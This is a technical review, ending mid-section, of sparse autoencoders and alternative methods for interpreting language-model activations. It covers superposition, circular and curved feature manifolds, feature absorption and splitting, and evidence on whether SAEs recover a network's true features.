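# Alternatives to Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Neural Network Activations, and Whether Sparse Feature Structure Should Be Assumed

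## Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break down the internal states of a larger one. Language models such as GPT-4 and Claude compute their output using long lists of unlabeled numbers, called activations. The field of mechanistic interpretability studies what these numbers represent and how the model uses them. An SAE rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry represents something a person can name, such as a language, a landmark or a type of programming error. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) calls SAEs and their close relatives the backbone of the field.

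The method assumes that activations are sums of this kind. Other methods do not start from this assumption. Some look for the description of the activations that takes the fewest bits, and some train a model of the probability distribution that activations follow. Another turns an activation into ordinary text and checks whether a second model can rebuild the activation from the text alone.

### The residual stream

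A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Most current language models are transformers, which look up a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) for each token and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple units called neurons, processes each token's vector separately.

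Each of the two components reads the vector, computes a result and adds that result to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original vector and everything earlier layers have added.

An activation is the vector that a network computes at one layer for one token, so a 50-layer model that processes 1,000 tokens produces 50,000 residual-stream activations. Each activation has a few hundred numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Researchers also study activations at other points in the network, such as the outputs of the MLP neurons.

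There is no particular reason to expect the individual numbers in the residual stream to mean anything. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that rotating the whole space, and adjusting the matrices that read from it and write to it, could change every coordinate without changing the model's behaviour. Far more neurons also write to the stream than it has dimensions. By their count, the ratio is about 100 to 1 by the middle of a 50-layer transformer.

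### Neurons, features and superposition

MLP neurons look like better units of meaning because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. Some do track one recognisable property, such as the neurons in vision models that respond to curves. Many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

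If neurons are the wrong unit, the usual replacement is the feature, a property of the input that a network is supposed to represent as a separable part of its activations. The term has proved hard to define more precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered calling any function of the input a feature, but that would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". Restricting the word to properties that people understand would exclude a chemical regularity that a protein-folding model had learned before any chemist discovered it. They settled on a loose definition, in which features are properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to.

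The linear representation hypothesis adds a claim about geometry. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, and an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the strength of that feature:

x ≈ a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

Only this last step has to be linear. Whether a sentence is sarcastic may depend on its words in a complicated way, but the network can still represent the answer along a single direction. Early support came from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Researchers define the hypothesis in different ways. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats it as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

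A space of d dimensions has only d mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably represents many more properties than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the network stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. This is plausible because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. The overlap causes interference, so when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. This interference is tolerable if each feature is sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, because overlapping features then seldom occur together.

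Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition by training a tiny network on synthetic data to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues considered it very unclear what carries over to real networks.

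Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they may seem. Bricken and colleagues considered a single on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each predicting a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires for two features, even though nothing is in superposition. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites earlier work in which sparse regularisation or neural noise produced polysemantic neurons as a by-product.

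### How a sparse autoencoder works

Suppose activations are sparse sums of feature directions. The researcher sees only the sums and has to recover both the directions and their strengths. An SAE attempts this with an encoder and a decoder. In the notation below, x is the activation, E and D are learned matrices, and b and c are learned offsets.

The encoder computes a code, z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c), where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of z is a latent. The code is much longer than the activation, often by a factor of eight or more, but nearly all its entries should be zero on any one input. L0, the number of nonzero latents, measures how sparse the code is.

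The decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Dz + b. Each column of D is one dictionary direction, so x̂ is the sum of the directions whose latents are active, each weighted by its latent's value, plus the offset b.

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets over millions or billions of activations, while the language model itself stays fixed, to make this loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

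The squared error term favors accurate reconstruction, and the L1 penalty after it favors codes whose latents are mostly zero or small. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Without a further constraint, the SAE could lower the penalty without losing accuracy by shrinking all its latents and lengthening its dictionary directions to match. Designers prevent this by fixing the length of the directions or by including that length in the penalty.

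Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty. Their encoder, TopK, keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero, which leaves the squared error as the main training loss. Later variants let the number of active latents vary between inputs.

A toy case shows the arithmetic. Take an activation of three numbers, x = (2, 1.88, 2.34), and a dictionary of four directions of length one:

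- d₁ = (1, 0, 0)
- d₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8)
- d₃ = (0, 0.8, −0.6)
- d₄ = (−0.8, 0.6, 0)

Suppose the offsets are zero and the encoder scores each direction by its dot product with x. The scores are 2, 3, 0.1 and about −0.47. With k = 2, the code is (2, 3, 0, 0) and the rebuilt activation is 2d₁ + 3d₂ = (2, 1.8, 2.4), with a squared error of 0.08² + 0.06² = 0.01. If d₁ stood for French and d₂ for legal subject matter, the code would mean "French, strength 2; legal, strength 3". The code leaves out the 0.1 along d₃, so any information it carried is lost.

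The L1 penalty has the drawback of pushing every strength below its true value. In the same example, with λ = 0.2, the code (2, 3, 0, 0) has a loss of 0.01 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.01. Cutting the strengths to 1.9 and 2.9 raises the squared error to 0.03 but lowers the penalty to 0.96, for a total of 0.99. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), which applies SAEs to reasoning models, gives this shrinkage as its reason for using TopK.

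### From images to language models

The underlying idea is older than language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) traces it to Olshausen and Field's 1997 work on sparse coding, which came out of the study of vision. In the early 2010s, SAEs trained directly on images learned latents for edges, according to *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025).

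In September 2023, Cunningham and colleagues published SAEs for the residual streams of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. The following month, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. Most of their analysis focused on a dictionary of 4,096 entries.

It was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model until May 2024, when *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 latents were active on the average token. The drawback of size was that about 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. A few weeks later, Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents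 on GPT-4 and kept the dead share to 7% by changing the initialisation and the loss.

### How latents get their labels

Training yields directions without names. To name a latent, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and look for what they have in common. The top texts for one latent in Claude 3 Sonnet all mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, and so Templeton and colleagues called it the Golden Gate Bridge feature. (Many papers call latents "features", although a latent may or may not correspond to a feature of the network.)

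Millions of latents are too many for people to label by reading the texts that activate each one most, so language models do most of the labelling. In Cunningham and colleagues' procedure, GPT-4 reads samples of text on which the latent was active and writes a description. A model then uses the description to predict the latent's activity on other samples, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Among the first five latents of one dictionary, "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than random guessing. On average, the latents scored well above directions from older methods such as principal component analysis, but the advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last.

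Labels based on the texts that most activate a latent describe its strongest activity, but most of its activity may be weaker. Bricken and colleagues found that Arabic made up 98% of the tokens that strongly activated a latent they had identified with Arabic script, but only 25% of those that barely activated it. That is still far above chance, since Arabic is 0.13% of the training text. The LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that the Golden Gate Bridge latent is mostly active on text unrelated to the bridge. A label can also be too broad and still score well. Gao and colleagues cite a latent that responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the explanation "stop" earned a high score.

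### Measures and tests

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) measures how well a method rebuilds activations. It compares the squared error with the error of always guessing the mean activation x̄, with both sums running over many activations:

FVE = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

An FVE of 1 means perfect rebuilding, and 0 is what guessing the mean would score. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet reached at least 0.65. A high FVE and a low L0 do not guarantee an interesting dictionary. Gao and colleagues give the extreme example of an SAE with unlimited latents, which could assign one to every possible activation and rebuild everything perfectly with a single active latent, without finding any structure.

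FVE also treats all errors alike, though some may affect the language model's predictions and others may not. Researchers therefore replace the original activation with the reconstruction, run the rest of the model, and measure how much its next-token prediction loss rises. How good the result looks depends heavily on the baseline. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE preserved 98.2% of GPT-4's performance when the rise in loss was compared with the rise from setting the activation to zero. Yet the same substitution left GPT-4 predicting text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its training compute. Gao and colleagues prefer the comparison based on training compute, because zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks good beside it.

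Probing tests whether an activation contains a given piece of information by training a simple classifier, usually a linear one, to predict a labelled property from the activation. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes probes that read places and dates from the activations of language models, and one that separates true statements from false ones across many topics. Such results are a large part of the evidence for linear representation. Gao and colleagues applied probing to SAEs. For each of 61 yes-or-no tasks, they looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer. A successful probe shows that the activation contains the information, but does not show whether the network uses it.

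Steering addresses that gap by adding a multiple of a direction to the activation, replacing x with x + αd, and observing how the output changes. The formal definition of a concept direction in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) requires that adding the direction make the concept more probable. Fixing a latent at a high value has the same effect as adding its dictionary direction. Bricken and colleagues did this with their Arabic-script latent while the model continued a list of the numbers from 1 to 10, and the change in the output fitted the label. In *Golden Gate Claude*, a public demonstration from May 2024, Anthropic turned up the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's answers began to centre on the bridge.

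## What a sparse autoencoder assumes about activations

The case for explaining a network with an SAE rests on five premises:

1. Concepts are directions in activation space, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present.
2. A network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions.
3. Only a few concepts are active on any one input.
4. Training for sparse reconstruction recovers the concepts' directions.
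5. The network uses those same directions in its computation.

The first three premises describe the activations. If there were no more concepts than dimensions, the dictionary would not need more directions than the activation has dimensions. When it does have more, many combinations of directions can add up to the same activation, and sparsity is the reason to prefer one of them. The last two premises are about what training finds, and they could fail even if the first three were true.

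### Concepts as directions

The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) defines it, is that all the features a network uses are directions, while the weak version is that some are. Plenty of evidence supports the weak version, but SAEs need something close to the strong one because the decoder can only add up directions. If a concept has some other shape, the SAE will still rebuild it out of directions, and the individual latents will give little sign of that shape.

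There are good reasons to expect transformers to store properties as directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that transformers process activations largely by multiplying them by matrices, which can change a property along a fixed direction with little distortion. Transformers also repeatedly rescale activations to a standard size, which preserves a property stored as a direction better than one stored as a length. Researchers have also used probes to find single directions for sentiment, gender and refusal, and steering along them reliably changes the model's behaviour. But the same 2026 paper considers the strong version of this claim almost certainly false for transformers, at least in a demanding form where every feature has a universal, disentangled direction that can be scaled up and down.

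Even a linear concept may not have a single direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the vector representing a feature and the vector that reads it off can be almost perpendicular. Suppose a network writes one feature as (1, 0) and another as (1, −0.01), which point almost the same way. The reading vector (1, 100) gives 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second, yet it is more than 89° from the first feature's vector. This works only because the reading vector is so long. If all the vectors have lengths near 1, the two vectors for a feature must nearly coincide, and different features must be nearly perpendicular. An SAE can handle either case, since its encoder and decoder are separate matrices.

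### Days of the week in a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) is the best-known challenge to the assumption that each concept has one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for features that need more than one dimension. Because a two-dimensional pattern may be two one-dimensional features, they excluded patterns that split into statistically independent parts, such as the latitude and longitude of a place, or into parts that never occur together, such as breeds of dog.

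They used SAEs for the search. In GPT-2, they grouped latents with similar dictionary directions into 1,000 clusters, rebuilt activations from one cluster at a time and plotted the results. In three clusters, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. These clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively, by how hard they were to split. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, also had circles for days and months.

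A circle on a plot may play no part in the model's computation. To test whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On similar prompts about months, they answered 125 and 143 of 144 correctly. The researchers then moved the activation for the starting day to another day's place on the circle, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also had the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 correctly, so having a circle does not guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

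All of this is consistent with an activation being a sum. The circle lies in a plane, and its contribution adds to the others as a single direction's would. Engels and colleagues therefore proposed a revised superposition hypothesis, in which an activation is a sum of many sparse features that each occupy a few dimensions instead of exactly one.

It is also unclear whether the weekday circle is continuous. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue that it is seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, as if the points between days stood for times of day. Gupta and colleagues saw the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but the shifts were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated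 to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

Their steering test was more direct. They gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the weekday's activation halfway to the next day. The hour the model predicted changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A change of the same size in a direction outside the circle's plane shifted the prediction by one to two hours. When a prompt mentioned "usually" one day and "sometimes" another, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle, not around it, so the points between days did not represent uncertainty either.

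Gupta and colleagues also found that moving activations around the circle in an early layer changed later activations in steps, slowly near each day and quickly between days. Earlier reports of smooth change came from interventions close to the output. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the model's tendency to predict weekday names explains part of the step pattern, and that a concept with seven values may be especially likely to look discrete. They did not test continuous concepts such as colour.

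Seven discrete states, one for each day of the week, are easier for an SAE to represent than a continuous circle, because seven latents could reconstruct them exactly. But seven evenly spaced directions in a plane are only about 51° from their neighbours, far from the nearly perpendicular directions that the superposition hypothesis leads us to expect. The code also identifies only which day is present, so we have to compare the dictionary directions to see that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday.

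### Counting characters along a curve

A variable with many more values gives a stronger case against single directions. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of fixed width. The model must track how many characters are already on the line, although it sees only tokens. A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicts this count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect, but this accuracy does not show that the model stores the count along a single direction.

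Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations at each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages follow a twisting curve rather than a single direction, with 95% of their variance in six dimensions. A linear probe can still predict the count well from such a curve if the count tends to rise along some axis, so high probe scores are weaker evidence for single directions than they appear.

The model also uses the curve. When the researchers replaced only the six-dimensional part of the activation with its average for a different count, the model changed where it broke the line. Deleting that part hurt the model's predictions much more when the next token was a line break than when it was anything else.

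Gurnee and colleagues argue that a curve represents 150 positions better than a straight line does. A straight line would need either very long activations or very small gaps between neighbouring positions, while a curve through several dimensions can keep the positions apart with activations of similar length.

The other reason is that extra dimensions let the model compare the count with the line's width. One attention head rotates the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, so a close match means the line is nearly full. With a single dimension, the head could only multiply the two numbers, and the product would grow with both of them whether or not they were close.

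### One variable, many latents

A circle is the simplest example of what an SAE does to a continuous variable. Suppose an activation can lie anywhere on a circle of radius 1. Two numbers, cos θ and sin θ, describe it exactly. Now suppose an SAE has to describe it with one active latent, chosen from n evenly spaced directions. The best choice is the nearest direction. If that direction is at an angle φ from the activation, the best strength is cos φ and the leftover error has length sin φ. The worst case is an activation halfway between two directions, which is π/n from both. The worst relative squared error is therefore:

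sin²(π/n)

This is about 0.19 for 7 directions and 0.004 for 50. The 50-latent dictionary would reconstruct the activations very well, and a researcher who labelled its latents would find 50 narrow detectors. These might look like separate concepts, though they all detect values of one variable.

If two latents could be active at once, three directions 120° apart would be enough to remove the error, because any point on the circle is a positive combination of two of them. The L1 penalty discourages using so few directions because it grows with the sum of the two strengths. With n evenly spaced directions, that sum is 1/cos(π/n) for a point halfway between two neighbours, which is 2 for 3 directions, 1.11 for 7 and 1.002 for 50. Adding directions keeps lowering the worst-case penalty, though by less and less. Engels and colleagues made a similar argument to explain why a circular feature should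 show up as a cluster of many similar latents.

The character count is also split across several latents. Gurnee and colleagues used a crosscoder with 10 million latents, a relative of the SAE that reads several layers at once. Ten of the latents divided up the counts from 1 to 150. For example, one was active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. Two were active for most counts, and the ten together closely reconstructed the curve. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* also reports latents in open models that respond to a limited range of positions, and notes that automatic labels often missed their role in counting.

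Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the counts in much the same way, although the circle example might suggest that a bigger dictionary would always divide a variable more finely. Some latents did split further according to the width of the line. They object that the latents make the explanation needlessly complicated, which they call a "complexity tax". They also credit the latents with making the discovery possible. Their first attempt, with one-dimensional probes, had failed because they did not know which quantities to look for.

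In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied the problem more systematically. They define a concept manifold as a curve or surface on which the values of one concept lie. They say that an SAE *captures* the manifold if a fixed group of latents can reconstruct all of it, with no more latents than the number of dimensions in the smallest flat space that contains it (two for a circle). Otherwise the SAE may *shatter* the manifold, using different latents for different regions, or *dilute* it across many overlapping latents.

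They first built artificial data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, and trained TopK SAEs on it. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active latents, and did worse with fewer or more. They then trained SAEs of five designs on activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens. These SAEs had 64, 128 or 256 active latents, and the researchers kept only those with an FVE above 0.85. The concepts they tested included temperature, colour, days and years.

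On average across concepts and SAE designs, reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents passed the number of dimensions, so the SAEs were spreading the shapes over more latents than the shapes had dimensions. For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that tracked the last digit and activated every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

Bhalla and colleagues do not conclude that SAEs are useless, because if the reconstruction is good, the code must still contain the shape, even though no single latent shows it. They recovered some shapes by grouping latents that tended to be active together or to exclude one another. The groups they found included known ones for temperature, colour and political bias, and a new one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. In a small comparison, with three concepts and three latents for each, grouping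 latents by the similarity of their dictionary directions, as Engels and colleagues had done, did not separate the concepts. Bhalla and colleagues regard all such regrouping as a workaround until there are methods that look for curved shapes directly.

### More concepts than dimensions, few at a time

It is harder to find direct evidence that language models store more concepts than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition can happen in toy models, but they did not show how many concepts a real model stores.

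Whether a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions also depends on how one counts concepts. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents character counts in six dimensions, which is far fewer than the number of concepts if each of the 150 counts is a concept, but more than necessary if the count is a single variable. We can't determine the right count from the size of a successful dictionary, since 50 latents may describe one circle. Superposition is still possible if concepts are curved. In Engels and colleagues' revised hypothesis, there are far more features than dimensions, and each feature has its own small subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others.

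Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, tried to measure sparsity directly. Earlier studies had mostly judged dictionaries by how easily people could describe the latents, which says little about whether activations really are sparse sums. Deng and colleagues fitted sparse dictionaries to activations and then estimated the number of active features from a "normalized loss":

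normalized loss = loss / (λ × largest strength)

The toy activation in the previous section had a loss of 1.01, with λ = 0.2 and a largest strength of 3. Its normalized loss is 1.01/0.6, or about 1.7, which corresponds to one latent at full strength and a second at about two-thirds strength. Counting the nonzero latents was less reliable. On artificial data with a known number of active features, the count was too high, while the normalized loss was close to the true number up to about 20 and then levelled off.

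The researchers applied the measure to token vectors from three families of small language models (BERT, TinyStories, and GPT-2 with its relative GPT-Neo). The vectors from all three families were much sparser than random data from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. In four small BERT models, every layer was sparse, and the first and last layers were the sparsest.

Gaussian noise is a weak baseline because it has no structure. Points on a circle would also look sparse, even though no sparse features produced them, because a dictionary of 50 directions can describe each point well with one active latent. The test therefore shows only that a sparse description exists, not that the network builds its activations from a few features. It is also less reliable where superposition is strongest. Deng and colleagues note that even a truly sparse sum begins to look Gaussian when features greatly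 outnumber dimensions.

Some concepts are not sparse. In text with fixed-width lines, every token has a character count, and Gurnee and colleagues describe the subspace for it as densely active. Each of the ten latents for the count is inactive over most of the count's range, so the code looks sparse even though the count is always present. The count also builds up from one token to the next, while a standard SAE treats each token's activation as independent of its neighbours. Sparsity is a much better assumption for a concept like the Golden Gate Bridge, which most text never mentions.

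### Encoders and the geometry they suit

The choice of encoder adds further assumptions because it limits the regions of activation space where a latent can be active. A ReLU latent is active when a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates is above some threshold, so its region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU, which sets latents to zero unless they exceed a learned threshold, has the same kind of region. With TopK, whether a latent is active depends on how its value compares with the others, so its region is a set of wedges that spread out from a point.

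Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that a latent can match a concept only if the concept fits the region the encoder allows. They also designed SpaDE, an encoder that measures how far the activation is from each of a set of learned points and activates the latents whose points are closest.

| Encoder | Where a latent is active | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
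| ReLU, JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | Those a flat boundary can separate from the rest |
| TopK | Wedges spreading from a point | Those that differ in angle and all have the same number of dimensions |
| SpaDE | Near a learned point | Those that lie far enough apart |

In one experiment, each concept was a cluster of points in a plane. Some clusters lay far enough from the origin that a straight line could separate each one from the rest, but others lay too close in for that. A latent's F1 score for a concept is 1 if the latent is active on all of the concept's points and on nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a separable cluster but no more than 0.5 on an inseparable one. TopK latents did somewhat poorly on both, and SpaDE latents scored 1 on both.

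Another experiment used five clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. ReLU, JumpReLU and SpaDE used more latents for clusters with more dimensions. TopK, which always uses k latents, explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions.

The researchers found a similar pattern in activations from a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar and from DINOv2, an image model. SpaDE's best latents matched parts of speech and image classes more closely than the other encoders' best latents did.

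All these concepts were mutually exclusive, since each point belonged to one cluster and each image to one class. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which matters because the usual argument for SAEs is about concepts that occur together, such as French and legal subject matter in the same sentence. The experiments do show that the choice of encoder affects which concepts an SAE finds, so a network may still represent a concept even if one SAE has no latent for it. They do not show which encoder is best for language models, and Hindupur and colleagues do not claim that SpaDE is.

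### Linear, sparse and interpretable

People often describe activations as sparse sums of interpretable directions. This description combines three claims, any of which can be true without the others: that activations are linear, that they are sparse, and that people can understand their parts.

The character count is easy to understand, and its contribution adds to the rest of the activation, but it is neither a single direction nor sparse. Gao and colleagues' extreme SAE, which has a separate latent for every possible activation, is as sparse as possible but explains nothing. One latent that Cunningham and colleagues examined was a sparsely active direction like the others, but its label predicted its activity worse than chance.

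Neither the SAE's loss nor any of the five premises requires features to be interpretable, so all five premises could hold for a network whose concepts nobody has words for. Good labels also do not show that a concept is a direction. Each of the 50 latents on the circle could have an accurate, high-scoring label, such as "angles from 30° to 37°", even though the network had only one variable, the angle, and no separate direction for any of those ranges.

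## Whether sparse features are found in the network or imposed on it

An SAE can return the wrong directions even when activations are sparse sums of concept directions. Its loss depends only on reconstruction error and the size of the code, and a dictionary that differs from the network's own sometimes has a lower loss. An odd pattern among the latents may therefore come from the network or from the SAE, and researchers need controls to tell which.

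### Splitting and absorption

Suppose a network represents "starts with S" as the direction (1, 0) and "snake" as the direction (0, 1). The activation for the word "snake" is then (1, 1), because it also starts with S. For simplicity, assume every other S-word has the activation (1, 0). An SAE whose dictionary contains just these two directions would give "snake" the code (1, 1), with an L1 penalty of 2λ.

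If the second dictionary direction is instead (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the original two, its latent can rebuild "snake" by itself at a strength of 1.41, which lowers the penalty for "snake" to 1.41λ. The penalty for each of the other S-words is still λ. The encoder can produce this code by giving the first latent the score x₁ − x₂, which is 1 for the other S-words and 0 for "snake". Both dictionaries rebuild every activation perfectly, so the changed dictionary has the lower loss even though it does not match the network. TopK creates a similar incentive, because the changed dictionary needs only one active latent for "snake" instead of two.

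As a result, the "starts with S" latent does not activate on "snake". Researchers call this feature absorption, because the snake latent has absorbed the first-letter feature. But the network's activation for "snake" still has a component of 1 along (1, 0), as it does for every other S-word, and a linear probe could find it.

The saving is possible because "snake" always comes with an S. If the network also used the snake direction for the Spanish word "culebra", with activation (0, 1), these two latents could not rebuild that activation, because no positive combination of (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) gives (0, 1).

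Feature splitting takes the same process further. If every S-word has its own direction as well as the shared one, an SAE with enough latents can lower the penalty by giving each word its own latent, leaving no general "starts with S" latent. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) cites an example from Bricken and colleagues. One latent in a small dictionary responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as text, while a larger dictionary had separate latents for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64.

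### What an optimal dictionary can contain

Dorrell shows that a general latent and a more specific one that always accompanies it cannot coexist in any dictionary that minimises the L1 loss. Take two latents with strengths z₁ and z₂. Let m₂ be the average of z₂ over all inputs, and let c be the cosine of the angle between the two dictionary directions. Now look only at the inputs on which latent 1 is inactive, and find the smallest and largest values of

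z₂/m₂ − 1

At an optimum, −c must lie between these two values.

Suppose latent 1 stands for dogs and latent 2 for labradors. The labrador latent is inactive whenever the dog latent is, so the expression always equals −1. The condition then requires c = 1, meaning the two latents have the same direction. Independent sparse features easily satisfy the condition, because z₂ is sometimes zero and sometimes far above its average while latent 1 is inactive. Mutually exclusive categories also satisfy it if each is absent from at least half of the inputs. Splitting and absorption both turn a hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories, such as "labrador" and "any other dog".

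The prediction held for a real SAE trained on GPT-2 activations. Dorrell tested about 3,700 of its latents and found no violations among 14 million pairs. Violations did appear when Dorrell ran the same SAE on French and German Wikipedia or on computer code. On French text, for example, a latent for French loan words was active very widely, including whenever a certain grammatical latent was active. Since the loss would produce a lack of overlapping hierarchies on English text anyway, that lack does not show that GPT-2 has no hierarchical concepts.

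The same analysis explains why some latents are dense, meaning active on a large share of tokens. In SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, latents active on 10% to 50% of tokens came in pairs with opposite directions. Dorrell solved the single-variable case exactly. If the variable is at its minimum on more than half of the inputs, the best code uses one latent. Otherwise it uses two that point in opposite directions, because a latent cannot be negative. The pairs disappear in SAEs that allow negative latent values.

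*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that dense latents reflect real properties of the network, and its classification includes latents for a token's position. This is compatible with Dorrell's result, since the network may have one dense variable that the SAE splits in two.

Dorrell also asks whether splitting ever stops as dictionaries grow. If an activation needs two latents, a single latent pointing in its direction would reconstruct it at a lower penalty, as with "snake". With unlimited latents, one optimal solution to the ordinary loss therefore gives every data point its own latent, as in Gao and colleagues' extreme SAE. A loss that counted the full length of the description would penalise this solution.

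Dorrell's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimum. They also assume an L1 penalty and a code unrestricted by an encoder, so they do not apply directly to TopK.

### When training misses the features

Training may also stop at a dictionary that is worse than the best one available. Tang and colleagues give an example with two features, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), that never occur together. The SAE has two latents and can use only one at a time. Suppose the first latent is active for both features and the second is dead. The SAE then minimizes its error by reconstructing both features as (½, ½), with a squared error of ½ each. No small change to the encoder alone or to the decoder alone lowers the loss, so training can get stuck with one latent that mixes two unrelated features, even though a perfect dictionary exists.

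Tang and colleagues prove that such traps are widespread when features are so rare that two seldom occur together. They also show that some dictionaries reach zero loss without containing any of the true directions.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests how often SAEs miss true features, using artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. The SAEs had the correct number of latents and the correct L0. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which fixes the total number of active latents across a batch of inputs instead of the number for each input, recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance in the activations.

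In a more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. The features they found were almost all among the most common.

BatchTopK did much better on Tang and colleagues' artificial data, recovering 85% of 1,000 features in 768 dimensions. This data had about 1.3 features per dimension, compared with 32 in the harder test. Even on this data, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs recovered no features at the required cosine similarity of 0.95. In the harder test, the first three premises hold by construction, so the failures are direct evidence against premise 4. However, the features in that test were independent of one another, unlike those of a real network.

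### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a latent with a good label reflects something the network has learned. They trained SAEs on three randomised versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Two versions replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. One of these kept the trained token vectors, and the other randomised those too. The third version used the models as they were before training. As a control, they fed the trained models a new random vector for each token, so the same word had a different vector each time it occurred.

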